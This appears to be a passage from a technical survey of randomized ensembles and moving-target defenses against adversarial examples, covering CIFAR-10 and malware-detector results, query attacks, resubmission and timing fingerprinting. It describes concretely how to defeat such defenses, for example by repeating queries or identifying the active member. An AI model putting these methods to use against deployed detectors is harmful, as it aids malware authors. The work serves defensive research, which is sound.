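EMPIR, which takes a majority vote of three networks, failed even faster. An attack that averaged the networks' probabilities and ran PGD for 100 steps cut accuracy to 1.5% at a perturbation budget of 0.031 (about 8/255). The original test had reported 13.5% at a budget three times as large. The attack wasn't ideal, because it counted all three networks when two wrong ones are enough to win the vote.

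They also broke an ensemble by Verma and Swami, reducing its accuracy from a reported 57% to under 5%. Each network in this ensemble learns a different way to split the categories into two groups, and the combined outputs identify one category. A defense that picks one network at random couldn't use these networks anyway, because none of them can identify a category by itself.

Dbouk and Shanbhag list GAL among the defenses that this study broke, but GAL is not one of the thirteen. Other evidence counts against GAL, such as the tests for *TRS*, in which dissimilar gradients alone failed. Yang, Zhang and colleagues also argue that the ADP and GAL scores are poor measures of whether two networks share weaknesses, so attacks still transfer between networks that score well.

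### Drawing at random from a DVERGE pool

A perturbation that fools an ensemble's averaged prediction may still leave some members correct, so it doesn't establish how well a randomly drawn member would do. Dbouk and Shanbhag tested random selection directly in their 2022 paper, using three ResNet-20 networks that the DVERGE team had trained on CIFAR-10 and drawing each with equal probability.

The pool looked excellent on the usual transfer test, with each of its three networks keeping about 87% accuracy on PGD attacks made for either of the others. But an attack made for a network fooled that network almost every time, so none was robust on its own. When an attack targets one network, a randomly chosen member of the pool is therefore about 58% accurate, the average of 0%, 87% and 87%. A table of transfer rates like MTDeep's would have given the same 58% as the worst case.

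At a budget of 8/255, the pool scored 43.4% under expected-loss PGD, about as much as one adversarially trained ResNet-20. The pool scored 14.9% under ARC, the attack that goes through the members one at a time.

The 14.9% accuracy under ARC shows that joint perturbations are common in this pool. If ARC had never fooled more than two of the three networks on the same image, accuracy could not have fallen below 33.3%. For accuracy to reach 14.9%, all three networks must have been wrong on at least 55% of the images. DVERGE training achieved its objective, since attacks on one network usually failed against the others. But it never uses perturbations aimed at several networks at once, so it does little to make the networks resist them.

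The test rules out plain DVERGE networks as a pool for random switching under a white-box attack. It doesn't refute the claims for DVERGE, which concern attackers without the weights and an ensemble that averages its models' outputs. Yang, Zhang and colleagues propose adding adversarial training when the attacker has the weights.

Dbouk and Shanbhag repeated the test with three ADP networks and three TRS networks, none of which was robust by itself either. ARC was a stronger attack than expected-loss PGD in every case, by a wide margin for the DVERGE and TRS pools.

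Training for dissimilar gradients can make expected-loss PGD fail without making the pool any safer. Suppose N members have gradients of length 1, with an average cosine of c between pairs. The squared length of the sum of the gradients is

N + N(N − 1) · c.

This can't be negative, so c can't be below −1/(N − 1), which is −0.25 for five members. GAL is lowest when every pair has this cosine, and the gradients then add up to zero. If each member is equally likely to be drawn, expected-loss PGD then has no gradient to follow, although each member may be as easy to fool as before. Actual training won't reach this extreme, but the penalty pushes the pool toward it.

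### BARRE: training against attacks on the whole pool

In 2023, Dbouk and Shanbhag proposed BARRE (Boosting Algorithm for Robust Randomized Ensembles), a method for training models that will be drawn at random.

1. Adversarially train the first network.
2. Add a copy of the latest network to the pool, and make all the drawing probabilities equal.
3. For each batch of training images, search for perturbations that fool as much of the pool as possible, including the new network. Train only the new network to classify the altered images correctly.
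4. After every ten passes through the training data, recompute the best drawing probabilities.
5. After 100 passes, freeze the new network and return to step 2, until the pool is large enough.

The third step is the main difference from BAT and DVERGE. If the attack left out the new network, that network could learn to resist attacks on the others but remain defenseless against attacks on itself, as BAT's second network did. Starting from a copy of a robust network also keeps the new network's risk low.

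Training has to keep each member's risk low and make it harder to fool several members with one perturbation. These aims conflict because a network can more easily differ from the rest if it is somewhat less robust itself.

Using ARC as the attack in the third step made the pool worse, though it seems the natural choice. In a test with two ResNet-20 networks, it gave higher robust accuracy on the training images but lower on new ones. Dbouk and Shanbhag suspect that what the network learns from ARC's perturbations doesn't carry over to new images. They therefore trained with a PGD attack adapted to the pool and used ARC only for testing.

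BARRE takes more computation than training the same number of networks separately. Each step of the attack requires a gradient from every member added so far, so the attacks for a pool of five take about 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15 units of computation, compared with 5 for five separate networks. The members must also be trained in sequence, while separate networks can be trained in parallel.

### Most of the gain comes without diversity training

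Dbouk and Shanbhag compared BARRE with two other ways of making a pool. The first adversarially trains each network separately from different random starting weights, with nothing else to make the networks differ. The second is MRBoost, a boosting method that Zhang and colleagues designed for averaged ensembles and that, like BARRE, adds one network at a time. All the pools shared the same first network, so none started with an advantage.

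The table shows accuracy in percent under ARC with a budget of 8/255. Each pool has five members, or four for ResNet-18, and a randomly chosen member classifies each input.

| Network and images | One network | Separate training | MRBoost | BARRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 42.0 | 45.8 | 46.7 | 47.4 |
| MobileNetV1, CIFAR-10 | 46.2 | 49.6 | 48.9 | 49.9 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 48.7 | 51.4 | 51.8 | 52.1 |
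| ResNet-20, CIFAR-100 | 17.7 | 19.7 | 21.0 | 21.1 |
| MobileNetV1, CIFAR-100 | 23.5 | 25.7 | 26.0 | 27.5 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 24.2 | 26.7 | 25.7 | 26.9 |

BARRE has the highest score in every row, but separate training provides most of the improvement. For ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, five separately trained networks gain 3.8 points over one network and BARRE gains 5.4, so about 70% of BARRE's gain comes without any attempt to make the networks differ. Over all six rows, that share ranges from 56% to 93%. MRBoost does worse than separate training in two rows, which suggests that networks that work well when averaged don't always work well when one is picked at random.

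The members' individual scores show why BARRE's lead is so small. For ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, every member is equally likely to be drawn, so the difference between the pool's accuracy and its members' average accuracy measures how much accuracy the random draw adds.

| Training | Average accuracy of members | Accuracy of pool | Added by the draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | 42.1 | 45.8 | 3.7 |
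| MRBoost | 39.6 | 46.7 | 7.1 |
| BARRE | 39.8 | 47.4 | 7.5 |

Training can make networks fail on different perturbations. With BARRE, drawing a network at random adds twice as much accuracy under attack as it does with separately trained networks, a difference of 3.8 points. However, BARRE's networks are individually less robust, which cancels 2.3 of those points. Their accuracy under attack falls from 42.0% for the first network to 37.0% for the fifth, while separately trained networks all stay at about 42%.

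A lead of 1.6 points is also small compared with the uncertainty in the attacks. Dbouk and Shanbhag found that ARC does better against an even draw if it takes the members in random order. This change alone lowered the scores of the three ResNet-20 pools by 0.7 to 1.1 points, though BARRE stayed ahead with either version of ARC. All the scores in the table come from the stronger version, but they predate the Lattice Climber Attack of 2025. An attack that finds more joint perturbations could reduce the apparent benefit of the draw.

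Still, these results are much more trustworthy than those for DVERGE or BAT. The score of the BARRE pool of ResNet-20 networks differs by only 2.4 points between expected-loss PGD and the stronger ARC attack, compared with 28 for DVERGE. The members are individually robust, so the pool's score depends less on the attacker failing to find a joint perturbation.

### How far the pools are from the limit

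The pool of five separately trained ResNet-20 networks would have a fifth of one network's risk, or a robust accuracy of 88%, if no perturbation fooled more than one of them. Its actual robust accuracy is 45.8%, about 8% of the way from one network's robust accuracy to that limit. BARRE's pool has a slightly lower limit of 87% and gets about 12% of the way there.

Dbouk and Shanbhag may be too hopeful in taking this distance from the limit as a sign that there is much room for improvement. The limit assumes that the networks share no weaknesses, and networks that learn the same task from the same images may not be able to get close to it. The experiments show that training can make the networks' weaknesses differ somewhat more, but not how much more they could differ.

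### What each answer costs

The better argument for drawing one member at random is that it takes less computation than averaging them all, although both methods require storing every member. The table compares both methods with larger single networks that had ordinary adversarial training, all on CIFAR-10. The averaged ensembles use MRBoost, and the last column gives the number of arithmetic operations.

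| System | Accuracy under ARC (%) | Clean accuracy (%) | Operations per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four ResNet-20, random draw (BARRE) | 46.4 | 76.0 | 81 million |
| Four ResNet-20, averaged | 46.3 | 77.0 | 324 million |
| One MobileNetV1 | 46.2 | 79.0 | 312 million |
| Four MobileNetV1, random draw (BARRE) | 49.4 | 79.5 | 312 million |
| Four MobileNetV1, averaged | 49.4 | 80.1 | 1.2 billion |
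| One ResNet-18 | 48.7 | 81.0 | 1.1 billion |

The random draw matches the average of four networks under attack with a quarter of the computation, although the average is slightly more accurate on clean images. With two or three networks, the average was up to 0.7 points better under attack. For ResNet-18, averaging three networks gave the same accuracy as averaging four, so the fair comparison there is a third of the computation, not a quarter.

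A single larger network, MobileNetV1, is about as robust as an averaged ensemble of four ResNet-20 networks, uses slightly less computation and is two percentage points more accurate on clean images. Dbouk and Shanbhag conclude that boosted averaged ensembles are obsolete for building classifiers that are both robust and efficient.

The random draw does better in this comparison. Drawing from four ResNet-20 networks is about as robust as using one MobileNetV1 and takes roughly a quarter of the computation. But MobileNetV1 is three points more accurate on clean images, and the developer has to train only one network. A random pool therefore makes most sense on a device that can store several networks but can run only a small one for each answer. If the device can run MobileNetV1, the pool of smaller networks has little advantage, and the developer would do better to compare one MobileNetV1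 with a pool of them.

### More recent ways to build diverse ensembles

Newer systems still use the earlier diversity methods as components. *Two is Better than One* (2025) describes a compact ensemble defense with versions based on ADP, GAL and DVERGE. With ResNet-18, the three versions' scores differ by less than two points in each test, so the choice among them seems to matter little for that architecture.

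*Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) reviews other work that combines diversity with adversarial training against many public models, and work that saves time by generating training examples with faster but weaker attacks. Training with weaker attacks is a known risk. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues found that several defenses made adversarial training less effective because the attack used in training often missed adversarial examples that a stronger attack would find.

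In 2022, Dbouk and Shanbhag called for random pools with provable protection. *CEAR* (Sadig, Maleki and colleagues, 2026) offers a proof for a different kind of ensemble, which trains each network with its own level of random noise, between 0.5 and 1.5 times a base level, and combines the networks' answers.

To certify an answer, the system classifies many noisy copies of the input and estimates how often the most common label comes up. If the estimate is precise enough to place that label's probability above one half with confidence, the system computes a radius within which no perturbation can change the answer. Otherwise it gives no answer. Sadig and colleagues report higher certified accuracy on average than earlier methods. However, their system runs every network on every noisy copy, so it loses the main advantage of a random draw, which is low computation per answer.

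## Does switching stop an attacker who can only send queries?

An attacker targeting an online service usually has no copy of the models and must learn from the service's answers alone. Some services return a score for each category, and others return only the top label. Picking a model at random for each query makes both kinds of answer less reliable, which slows the attacker's search. But it also means that an input that failed once may succeed when the attacker sends it again.

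### Searching for a boundary with unreliable answers

An attacker who sees only labels can start from an input that the classifier already gets wrong and search the line between it and the original input for the decision boundary. Each query halves the segment where the boundary can be. If one answer is misleading, the attacker discards the half that contains the boundary and keeps searching the other half.

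Simon-Gabriel, Sheikh and Krause (2021), in *PopSkipJump*, measured how little randomness causes this. They randomly changed a small share of a digit classifier's answers and recorded the median size of the image change each attack needed.

| Answers changed at random | Standard attack | Standard attack, majority of three answers per point | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.006 | 0.005 | 0.006 |
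| 5% | 0.022 | 0.007 | 0.006 |
| 10% | 0.036 | 0.013 | 0.006 |

When 5% of the answers are wrong, the standard attack needs to change the input almost four times as much as when all are correct. The adaptive attack estimates how noisy the answers are near the boundary and sends more queries where the noise matters most. It does as well with 10% of answers wrong as with none, and uses fewer than half as many queries as the attack that sends each query three times.

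A pool's answers are random only where its members disagree. Along the line from an original image to a misclassified one, the members change their answers one after another, so the probability of a correct answer falls in steps from 1 to 0. The answers are therefore noisy only in the middle, where the attacker searches. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues mention drawing answers from several classifiers as one source of such noise, but they tested other sources, the closest of which was dropout. Dropout switches off random parts of a network, so each answer comes from a slightly different network.

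Scores allow a finer search. The attacker can compare the score f(x) for an image with the score after a small step of size μ in a random direction u, and estimate the slope as

[f(x + μu) − f(x)] / μ.

As Byun, Go and Kim (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise for Defending Against Query-based Black-Box Attacks*, point out, such attacks assume that each score belongs to exactly the input that the attacker sent. A defender who adds a little random noise to every input breaks that assumption. Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, prove an upper limit on the number of queries an attack needs, which grows with

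(ν/μ + √2/2)²,

where ν is the size of the defender's noise. If the noise is as large as the attacker's step, the limit is nearly six times as high as without noise. The attacker can take larger steps, but they give a poorer estimate of the slope.

Switching between models could disturb the estimate even more. Suppose one model gives the correct label a score of 0.95 and another gives it 0.90 for the same image. If each answers one of the attacker's two queries, the switch alone adds a difference of 0.05, which doesn't shrink when the attacker's step does.

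### What it costs to average the noise away

An attacker can estimate what share of draws an input fools by sending it many times. The error of this estimate shrinks with the square root of the number of queries. After 100 repeats it is about 5 percentage points, just small enough to tell an input that fools 40% of draws from one that fools 50%. An attacker who had to do this at every point of a long search would need very many queries.

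Qin and colleagues measured how many extra queries this takes for an attack that estimates gradients on CIFAR-10. They raised the attacker's total query limit in line with the number of repeats.

| Repeats of each query | Attacks that failed | Average queries per successful attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.4% | 1,448 |
| 5 | 36.1% | 4,078 |
| 10 | 34.2% | 5,763 |

Going from one query to five helps the attacker much more than going from five to ten. With a limit of 10,000 queries on ImageNet, repeating queries made the same attack slightly worse because it left fewer for the search. An attack that tries random changes and keeps the useful ones gained more from repeating. Its failure rate on CIFAR-10 fell from 30.1% to 12.1% with ten repeats, under the same limit.

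The best argument for randomness in their results is that adding noise to an already robust, adversarially trained network raised the failure rate of the random-change attack from 49.9% to 73.0%, even though they tuned the attack's step size and number of repeats against the noise. The noise lowered accuracy on clean images from 89.5% to 87.4%.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion, that several randomized defenses add almost no robustness. The two results are compatible because the attacks had different query limits. Qin and colleagues stopped each of these attacks at 10,000 queries, while the adaptive attack may use a million when the noise is high. Random answers therefore increase the number of queries an attack needs, and how well this protects a service depends on how many queries an attacker can pay for or send unnoticed.

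An attacker who repeats queries selectively may also need few extra ones. *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning* (2018) simulates an attacker who repeats every early probe and discards those whose answers change. This simple filter raised the attack's success rate by 16.7%.

### Measuring protection in queries

In 2026, Memarzadehsaghezi and colleagues introduced RESSAP, a system that gives each classifier its own subset of features. To test it, they trained ten classifiers, drew three at random for each query and added up their outputs. They measured protection by counting the queries an attacker needed to change the answer for each input. For 78% of inputs, the attacker needed more queries against RESSAP than against a single support vector machine. Without the random draw, the share was 65.5%.

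These percentages measure how often RESSAP needed more queries, not how many more it needed. The random draw also looks less important when judged by the attack's success rate.

| System | Accuracy without attack (%) | Attack success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Single support vector machine | 94.2 | 100 |
| RESSAP without feature selection | 91.7 | 51.5 |
| RESSAP without added training noise | 97.2 | 36.8 |
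| RESSAP without the random draw | 96.5 | 35.6 |
| Full RESSAP | 96.5 | 32.5 |

Nearly all of the protection remains when the same classifiers answer every query. Choosing the classifiers at random adds about three percentage points, while the choice of features adds 19.

The data were 600 artificial points with ten features each, labeled by whether a point's distance from zero was above or below the median. Memarzadehsaghezi and colleagues acknowledge that this may not reflect real applications, and they compared RESSAP with no other robust system. The only attack they tested searches along lines by repeated halving, so a misleading answer can send it in the wrong direction. It was designed for classifiers in which one category occupies a convex region. The attack therefore suits a support vector machine trained on these points better than a combination of several classifiers, and some of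 the fall from 100% may come from this mismatch. An attacker who repeats queries, or adapts to the noise as in *PopSkipJump*, might do considerably better.

### When a failed attempt costs nothing

An attacker who has found an input that fools some of the models may only need to keep resubmitting it. If the input fools a fifth of randomly drawn models, ten independent attempts all fail with probability 0.8¹⁰, or 0.11, so at least one succeeds with probability 0.89. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) calls this the nag factor, after children who keep asking until a parent gives in. Resubmitting an input doesn't help against a fixed classifier, which gives the same answer every time.

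Even one extra attempt can cancel the benefit of switching. In the earlier two-model example, choosing each model with equal probability lowered the adversarial risk from 0.50 to 0.47. The attacker can fool both models at once on 34% of inputs and exactly one of them per attempt on another 26%. With two attempts, the attacker succeeds on three-quarters of that 26%, so the risk rises to 0.34 + 0.75 × 0.26, or 0.535. With unlimited attempts, the risk approaches 0.60, which is worse than either model alone, because the pool eventually fails on every input where the attacker can fool any of its members.

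Lucas and colleagues tested random noise, not a pool of models. They compared randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and reports the most common answer, with a version that reuses the same noise every time. They counted an image as correct only if every attempt gave the right answer. By this measure, the random version became less accurate on ordinary CIFAR-10 test images as the number of attempts grew, even with the usual 100 noisy copies per answer.

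They also attacked three noise-based defenses in a white-box test, with fresh noise and with fixed noise. Fixing the noise made little difference for two of them. The third uses an image generator to clean up each input, and its accuracy under attack fell from 88% to 67% when the noise was fixed. Alternating between two noise patterns raised it to 83%, and three patterns matched the original. Lucas and colleagues take this as evidence that most of the robustness comes from the cleaning, and they advise defenders to avoid randomness where possible. But a 21-point loss is large, and it could mean either that the randomness protects the images or that it only disrupts the attack used in the test.

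A defender could use a secret key to tie the draw to the input, so that the same image always goes to the same member of the pool. The attacker could then no longer get a new draw by resending an identical image, but could still get one by slightly changing a single pixel.

### When the attack has to work every time

Some attackers need to succeed only once. A spammer wants a message to reach an inbox, and a malware author may need to get just one copy of a program past a filter. Others need the same input to keep working. A program that stays on a computer may be scanned again every day, and an altered road sign has to fool a car's classifier in frame after frame. The table compares these two situations over ten independent draws.

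| Share of draws the input fools | At least one success in ten | Ten successes in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 89% | 0.00001% |
| 50% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| 90% | Almost 100% | 35% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

Random switching seriously hinders an attacker in the last column, unless the change to the input fools nearly every model in the pool. A fixed model doesn't offer this protection, because an input that fools it once will fool it at every scan.

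A car doesn't have to classify every frame correctly, though. It can classify a sign many times while approaching and act on the most common answer. An input that fools 20% of the random draws will then almost never change the car's decision, while one that fools 80% almost always will.

### Four defenses against attacks on malware detectors

Rashid and Such ran the broadest comparison of moving-target defenses against attackers who can only send queries. They tested DeepMTD (the later version of fMTD), Morphence, MTDeep and StratDef. The baselines were an adversarially trained neural network, majority voting and veto voting. Majority voting labels a program malware if most of the models do, while veto voting does so if any one of them does.

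The experiments used three datasets: DREBIN and AndroZoo for Android, and SLEIPNIR for Windows. The datasets represent each program as a list of features it has or lacks, such as the permissions it requests. The attacker could only make changes that should leave the program working. On SLEIPNIR, this ruled out removing features, which made the attacks harder. The attacks changed these lists rather than actual programs, so some successes might be difficult to reproduce with real software.

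The black-box attacker sees only the detector's verdicts and knows roughly what kind of features it uses. The gray-box attacker also has the training data and knows how common each feature is. Neither knows that the detector uses a moving-target defense. Both can run a transfer attack, where they train substitute models and make adversarial examples against those, or a query attack, where they keep adding features of harmless programs to the malware until the detector accepts it.

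The table shows the percentage of attacks that evaded detection.

| Dataset | Black-box transfer, average | Black-box transfer, peak | Black-box query, average | Gray-box query, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DREBIN | 56 | 96.3 | 72 | 84.6 |
| SLEIPNIR | 12.9 | 42.3 | 69 | 91 |
| AndroZoo | 50.3 | 96.1 | 90.3 | 79.6 |

The query averages cover the baselines as well as the moving defenses. The transfer percentages exclude examples that failed against the attacker's own substitutes. The most successful transfer attack used four different types of substitute and sent an example only if it fooled at least three of them. This is similar to how an attacker with the full pool would look for a joint perturbation.

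Most defenses failed within 100 queries on the Android datasets and 150 on SLEIPNIR. StratDef and veto voting did best on DREBIN, where about 20% of black-box query attacks succeeded against them. On AndroZoo, StratDef stopped more than 99% of transfer attacks, but the query attack still evaded it.

Rashid and Such also sent each successful example to the same defense 100 times. Against DeepMTD, Morphence and MTDeep, every example worked all 100 times, as it did against the fixed baselines. Against StratDef, examples from the black-box transfer attack worked on average 95% of the time on DREBIN, 53% on SLEIPNIR and 65% on AndroZoo. An example that works 53% of the time has a 78% chance of working at least once in two attempts, so this inconsistency matters mainly to an attacker who needs every attempt to work.

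The perfect scores against the other three systems are weak evidence about random switching, because those systems hardly changed during the tests. MTDeep's game put all the probability on one model. DeepMTD makes new models only when it is idle, and its answers hardly varied in the tests. Morphence's answers stay fixed until it reaches its query limit, and 100 repeats use only a small part of that limit. Of the four, only StratDef chose randomly between models from one query to the next.

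The majority vote and the veto vote used the same models as StratDef. StratDef's random draw resisted the query attack much better than the majority vote did, while the veto vote was about as robust as StratDef on DREBIN and more robust on AndroZoo. This fits the proof that, with two categories, some voting threshold always does at least as well as a random draw. But the veto vote had many more false alarms than most of the other defenses, because it flags a harmless program if even one model misclassifies it, and this could make it unusable in practice. Morphence also had more false alarms than StratDef.

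Having the training data did not always help the attackers. Substitutes trained on a defense's own answers often imitated it better than substitutes trained on the original data. The gray-box query attack needed fewer queries than the black-box version, with 44% fewer on SLEIPNIR. Rashid and Such say that it also evaded detection about 20% more often, but their averages show gains of 22 points on SLEIPNIR and 13 on DREBIN, and a loss of 11 on AndroZoo. Attacks that reused one fixed set of changes on many programs had average success rates of only 3.3% to 20%.

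They recommend that defenders use models from different families, avoid static systems, change the system on a schedule that users can't influence, assume that settings will leak, and watch for attacks in progress. Their results only partly support avoiding static systems, because the veto vote is static and was among the hardest to evade.

An attacker's queries resemble one another, so the defender could address repeated attempts directly by comparing each query with earlier ones and blocking a user who keeps sending near copies. Qin and colleagues note that an attacker can respond by spreading the queries over a long period, which forces the defender to store and search a much longer history.

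### What pool renewal can and cannot undo

Replacing all the members makes some of the attacker's knowledge useless, such as a copy of one member or the precise location of its boundary. Amich and colleagues say they renew the pool in Morphence for this reason, because an attacker who guesses the number of members could eventually work out which one answers which kind of query.

However, the pool has to be replaced before the attack finishes. Rashid and Such sent one file to Morphence thousands of times and watched for the verdict to change. From the pattern of changes, they estimated that Morphence replaced its pool after at most 1,000 queries. If an attack takes 150 queries, an attacker who knows this limit can complete six attacks on each pool. A limit of 100 queries would interrupt many attacks but require ten times as much training.

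Replacing the pool after a set number of queries also lets the attacker decide when it changes. If an input fails against the current members, the attacker can use up the remaining queries and try the same input on the next pool. Replacing the pool at set times or at random would stop the attacker from forcing a change, though the attacker could still wait for one.

Adding new models to the pool doesn't remove weaknesses that come from the task and the training data. In the renewal test by Amich and colleagues, most CIFAR-10 images that fooled the first pool also fooled later ones, though few digit images did. The gray-box transfer attacks on malware detectors show this more clearly. Their examples were made from the training data without any queries, and still evaded the moving defenses at least 55% of the time on DREBIN. Retraining on the same data doesn't make that attacker's knowledge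 out of date. The production malware detector tested in 2025 had the same weakness.

Morphence-2.0 did well against a query attack that estimates gradients. It classified 98.6% of attacked digits and 75.1% of attacked CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with about 59% on both for one adversarially trained model. Amich and colleagues credit the changing pool, but the attacker faced no random noise between pool renewals. On CIFAR-10, the original Morphence scored only 62.8%, which suggests that most of the gain came from the added detector. The attack also used the same large perturbation budget as before, which makes altered images easy to detect.

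### Working out which member is active

If a member stays in use for a while, an attacker who can identify it knows when to send an input that fools it. Sengupta and Chowdhary studied this risk for cloud software. Besides the four Python versions, they tested a website built from three web servers, three Python versions and three databases, which gives 27 combinations. The attacker only measured response times.

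The databases differed by up to 13.8 milliseconds and the web servers by 3.2. Every request waited about 8 milliseconds for the database, which hid any difference between the Python versions. An attacker able to detect a difference of 1.9 milliseconds could narrow the 27 combinations to nine. One able to detect 0.1 milliseconds, about the limit set by the network between two nearby data centers, could narrow them to three. The number of combinations therefore greatly overstated how much was hidden.

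How precisely an attacker can measure depends on how long each configuration stays active. If single measurements vary by σ, the attacker sends r queries per second and the configuration stays active for Δ seconds, the smallest difference the attacker can detect is about

σ / √(rΔ).

Adding random delays raises σ, but a patient attacker can average them away. Switching more often works better because it limits the number of measurements an attacker can take between switches. In the test with four Python versions, response times varied by 1.2 to 1.4 milliseconds from one call to the next, and the slow version took longer than the others by less than a third of that. The difference was clear after 500 calls to each version, but an attacker would learn almost nothing from a single call. Picking a new version at random for every query therefore hides a gap this small quite well.

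Classifiers' running times can differ by much more than that, especially in a mixed pool like StratDef's. Variety makes members less likely to share weaknesses, but it can also make them easier to tell apart. Copies of one base model, as in Morphence, take about the same time to run but share more weaknesses. A defender can make timing less revealing by holding every answer until the slowest member would have finished, but this makes all users wait.

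An attacker could use exact scores to identify which member answered, even when response times don't reveal it. If a pool has five fixed members, sending the same image repeatedly returns only five different sets of scores. A slightly altered image will usually get scores close to one of those sets, so the attacker can guess which member answered. As with response times, the attacker can then sort the answers by member and avoid much of the noise that switching was supposed to add. Returning only labels, or heavily rounded scores, removes most of this information.
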